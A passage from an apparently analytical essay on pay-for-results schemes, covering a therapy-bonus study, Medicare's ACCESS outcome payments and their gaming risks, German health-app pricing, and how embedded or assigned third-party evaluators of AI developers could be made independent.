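The bonuses had a large effect. Organisations in the bonus group averaged 116% more months of competent treatment than the others and 325% more patients who received the intended treatment, while their total costs were only 5% higher. The checks cost about $29 per monthly review and $44 per patient review, which was a noticeable part of the budget but small compared with the cost of the treatment itself.

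Garner and colleagues also report a 325% increase in days of abstinence. They calculated this figure from the link between receiving the intended treatment and staying abstinent, so it is not separate evidence that patients in the bonus group did better.

The method suits work that a recording can capture. A rater can hear whether a therapist taught a patient how to refuse drugs, but would find it much harder to judge whether two weeks of low mood were mild or moderate. Therapists also had to record only four-fifths of their sessions, so they could leave out the worst ones.

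### Medicare pays for digital care by results

On 5 July 2026, Medicare began a ten-year test of outcome payments called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). Participating organisations care for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, often using apps, remote consultations and connected devices. CMS expects these payments to suit AI-supported services in particular, because an organisation that spends little on each extra patient can more easily risk part of its fee.

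CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the rules through 2027. An organisation can receive up to $180 for the first year of treating a patient with depression or anxiety, and up to $420 for one with diabetes or certain heart and kidney conditions. Medicare pays up to half of its share in monthly instalments and holds back the rest until the year ends.

The organisation earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If only 40% do, it earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of that amount. If 25% or fewer do, it earns half. Medicare can also cut the payment if too many patients receive similar services elsewhere.

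| Measure | Target for the year |
|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | A fall of at least 5 points for patients who start at 10 or above; a final score below 10 for the rest |
| Anxiety (GAD-7, a similar seven-item questionnaire) | A fall of at least 4 points for patients who start at 10 or above; a final score below 10 for the rest |
| Blood pressure | Systolic pressure below 130, or a fall of at least 15 |
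| Weight | Weight loss of 5%, or a final body mass index below 30 without a gain of more than 5% |

Patients answer the questionnaires and may report their own weight, but blood pressure and laboratory results must come from approved measurements. The organisation that earns the money sends all the figures to CMS. Each organisation's medical director must "reasonably validate" them, but the organisation employs or contracts that doctor.

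Some of the rules deal well with problems in earlier schemes. Because the depression target measures change, a patient who goes from 24 to 12 counts as a success, but one who goes from 11 to 9 does not. Patients who drop out or whose final score is missing count as failures unless they have moved away or lost their eligibility, so an organisation can't raise its average by losing contact with patients who are doing badly.

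CMS also gives organisations a financial reason to report mistaken diagnoses of high blood pressure. If a patient joins because of a reported diagnosis and later readings show it was wrong, an organisation that submits those readings can keep up to two months of payments, but one that withholds them must return everything it received for that patient.

The first score remains a weak point because a higher one can double the payment and make a five-point improvement easier to achieve. A patient must score at least 10 on one of the two questionnaires to qualify for the first-year rate of $180 on the basis of those symptoms. Some patients with lower scores and a history of depression can join at the follow-on rate of $90. Patients give the answers, but the organisation decides when to ask the questions and how to explain them.

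The organisation can also choose when to take the last score. For depression and anxiety, it may submit a final result at any time from 180 days before the year ends to 60 days after, a window of eight months. If the patient gets worse after an early success, the success still counts, although CMS monitors the later scores. CMS originally planned to require results at the end of the year even from patients who had already met their targets, to make sure that improvements lasted. Under the newer rule, an organisation could keep testing a patient whose mood goes up and down, and submit a score from a good week.

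The payment formula also creates strong pressure to record more successes, but only over a limited range. Medicare's share of the first-year payment for depression is $144. Between success rates of 25% and 50%, each additional success is worth $288 to the organisation because it raises the payment for every patient. Further successes above 50% add nothing to the payment, so an organisation at 48% has far more reason to find a few more five-point improvements than one at 60%.

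Some patients would meet the target without any help. CMS plans a randomised evaluation with a control group, which could show how much the programme adds. There can't be any final results yet, because even patients who joined on the first day cannot have a final depression score before January 2027, and their full year ends in July.

### Performance-based prices for German health apps

German doctors can prescribe approved health apps, and public health insurers pay for them. Germany's Digital Act of 2024 requires that, from 2026, at least 20% of an app's price depend on its performance. The maker negotiates the price with the national association of health insurers. The act also requires makers to measure how much patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their own health.

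The financial stake is smaller than in ACCESS. At the minimum share, €40 of a €200 app price depends on performance, and the maker keeps the other €160 whatever the results. As in ACCESS, however, the company being paid also collects the data. Usage is especially easy to influence, because a maker could increase the time patients spend on the app by sending more reminders or lengthening the exercises, whether or not patients felt better.

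### Outside evaluators for AI models

Outside evaluation of AI models is changing quickly, but so far mostly through promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, ANI reported.

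An evaluator inside a company could see things a published report leaves out, such as test runs the company did not count or how much effort it put into elicitation. AI tests leave detailed logs, which an evaluator could check much as Garner and colleagues' rater checked recordings of therapy. At Anthropic, an embedded evaluator might also have noticed that the follow-up of the staff survey was selective.

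But an evaluator who works inside a company depends on it for access. Anthropic and OpenAI made these commitments themselves, so they will choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement unless they give those powers to someone else. METR's recent reviews show why the terms matter, because both companies had some power to block what METR published.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If a company's board picks the auditor and the company pays, the arrangement will resemble an ordinary financial audit. But the accord creates no legal penalties for false safety ratings, whereas financial auditors and directors can face them for false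 accounts.

States could make such checks compulsory. Illinois plans annual audits from 2028, and California has pursued a registry of AI auditors. A compulsory audit stops developers from avoiding outside scrutiny altogether, and a registry could help the public see which auditors are qualified. Neither is enough if developers can still choose and pay a lenient auditor. Gujarat already had compulsory audits and certified auditors when its factories were buying false pollution readings.

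If the Gujarat reform were applied to AI, developers would pay into a common fund and a public body would assign the evaluators. A second team would repeat some of the tests, and developers could not block the results. Assigning evaluators would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can test the most capable models, and many of those have already worked with the developers whose models they would test. The public body would also need enough expertise to recognise a weak evaluation.

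It would also have to decide what the evaluator should judge. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy could approve a decision based on a badly chosen threshold or a test that was too hard for the model. An evaluator who judges the danger separately provides a better check, but may have a stake in the answer too. Such an evaluator might rate the danger too low if they hope for more work from the developer, or too high if they have built their reputation on warning about AI.
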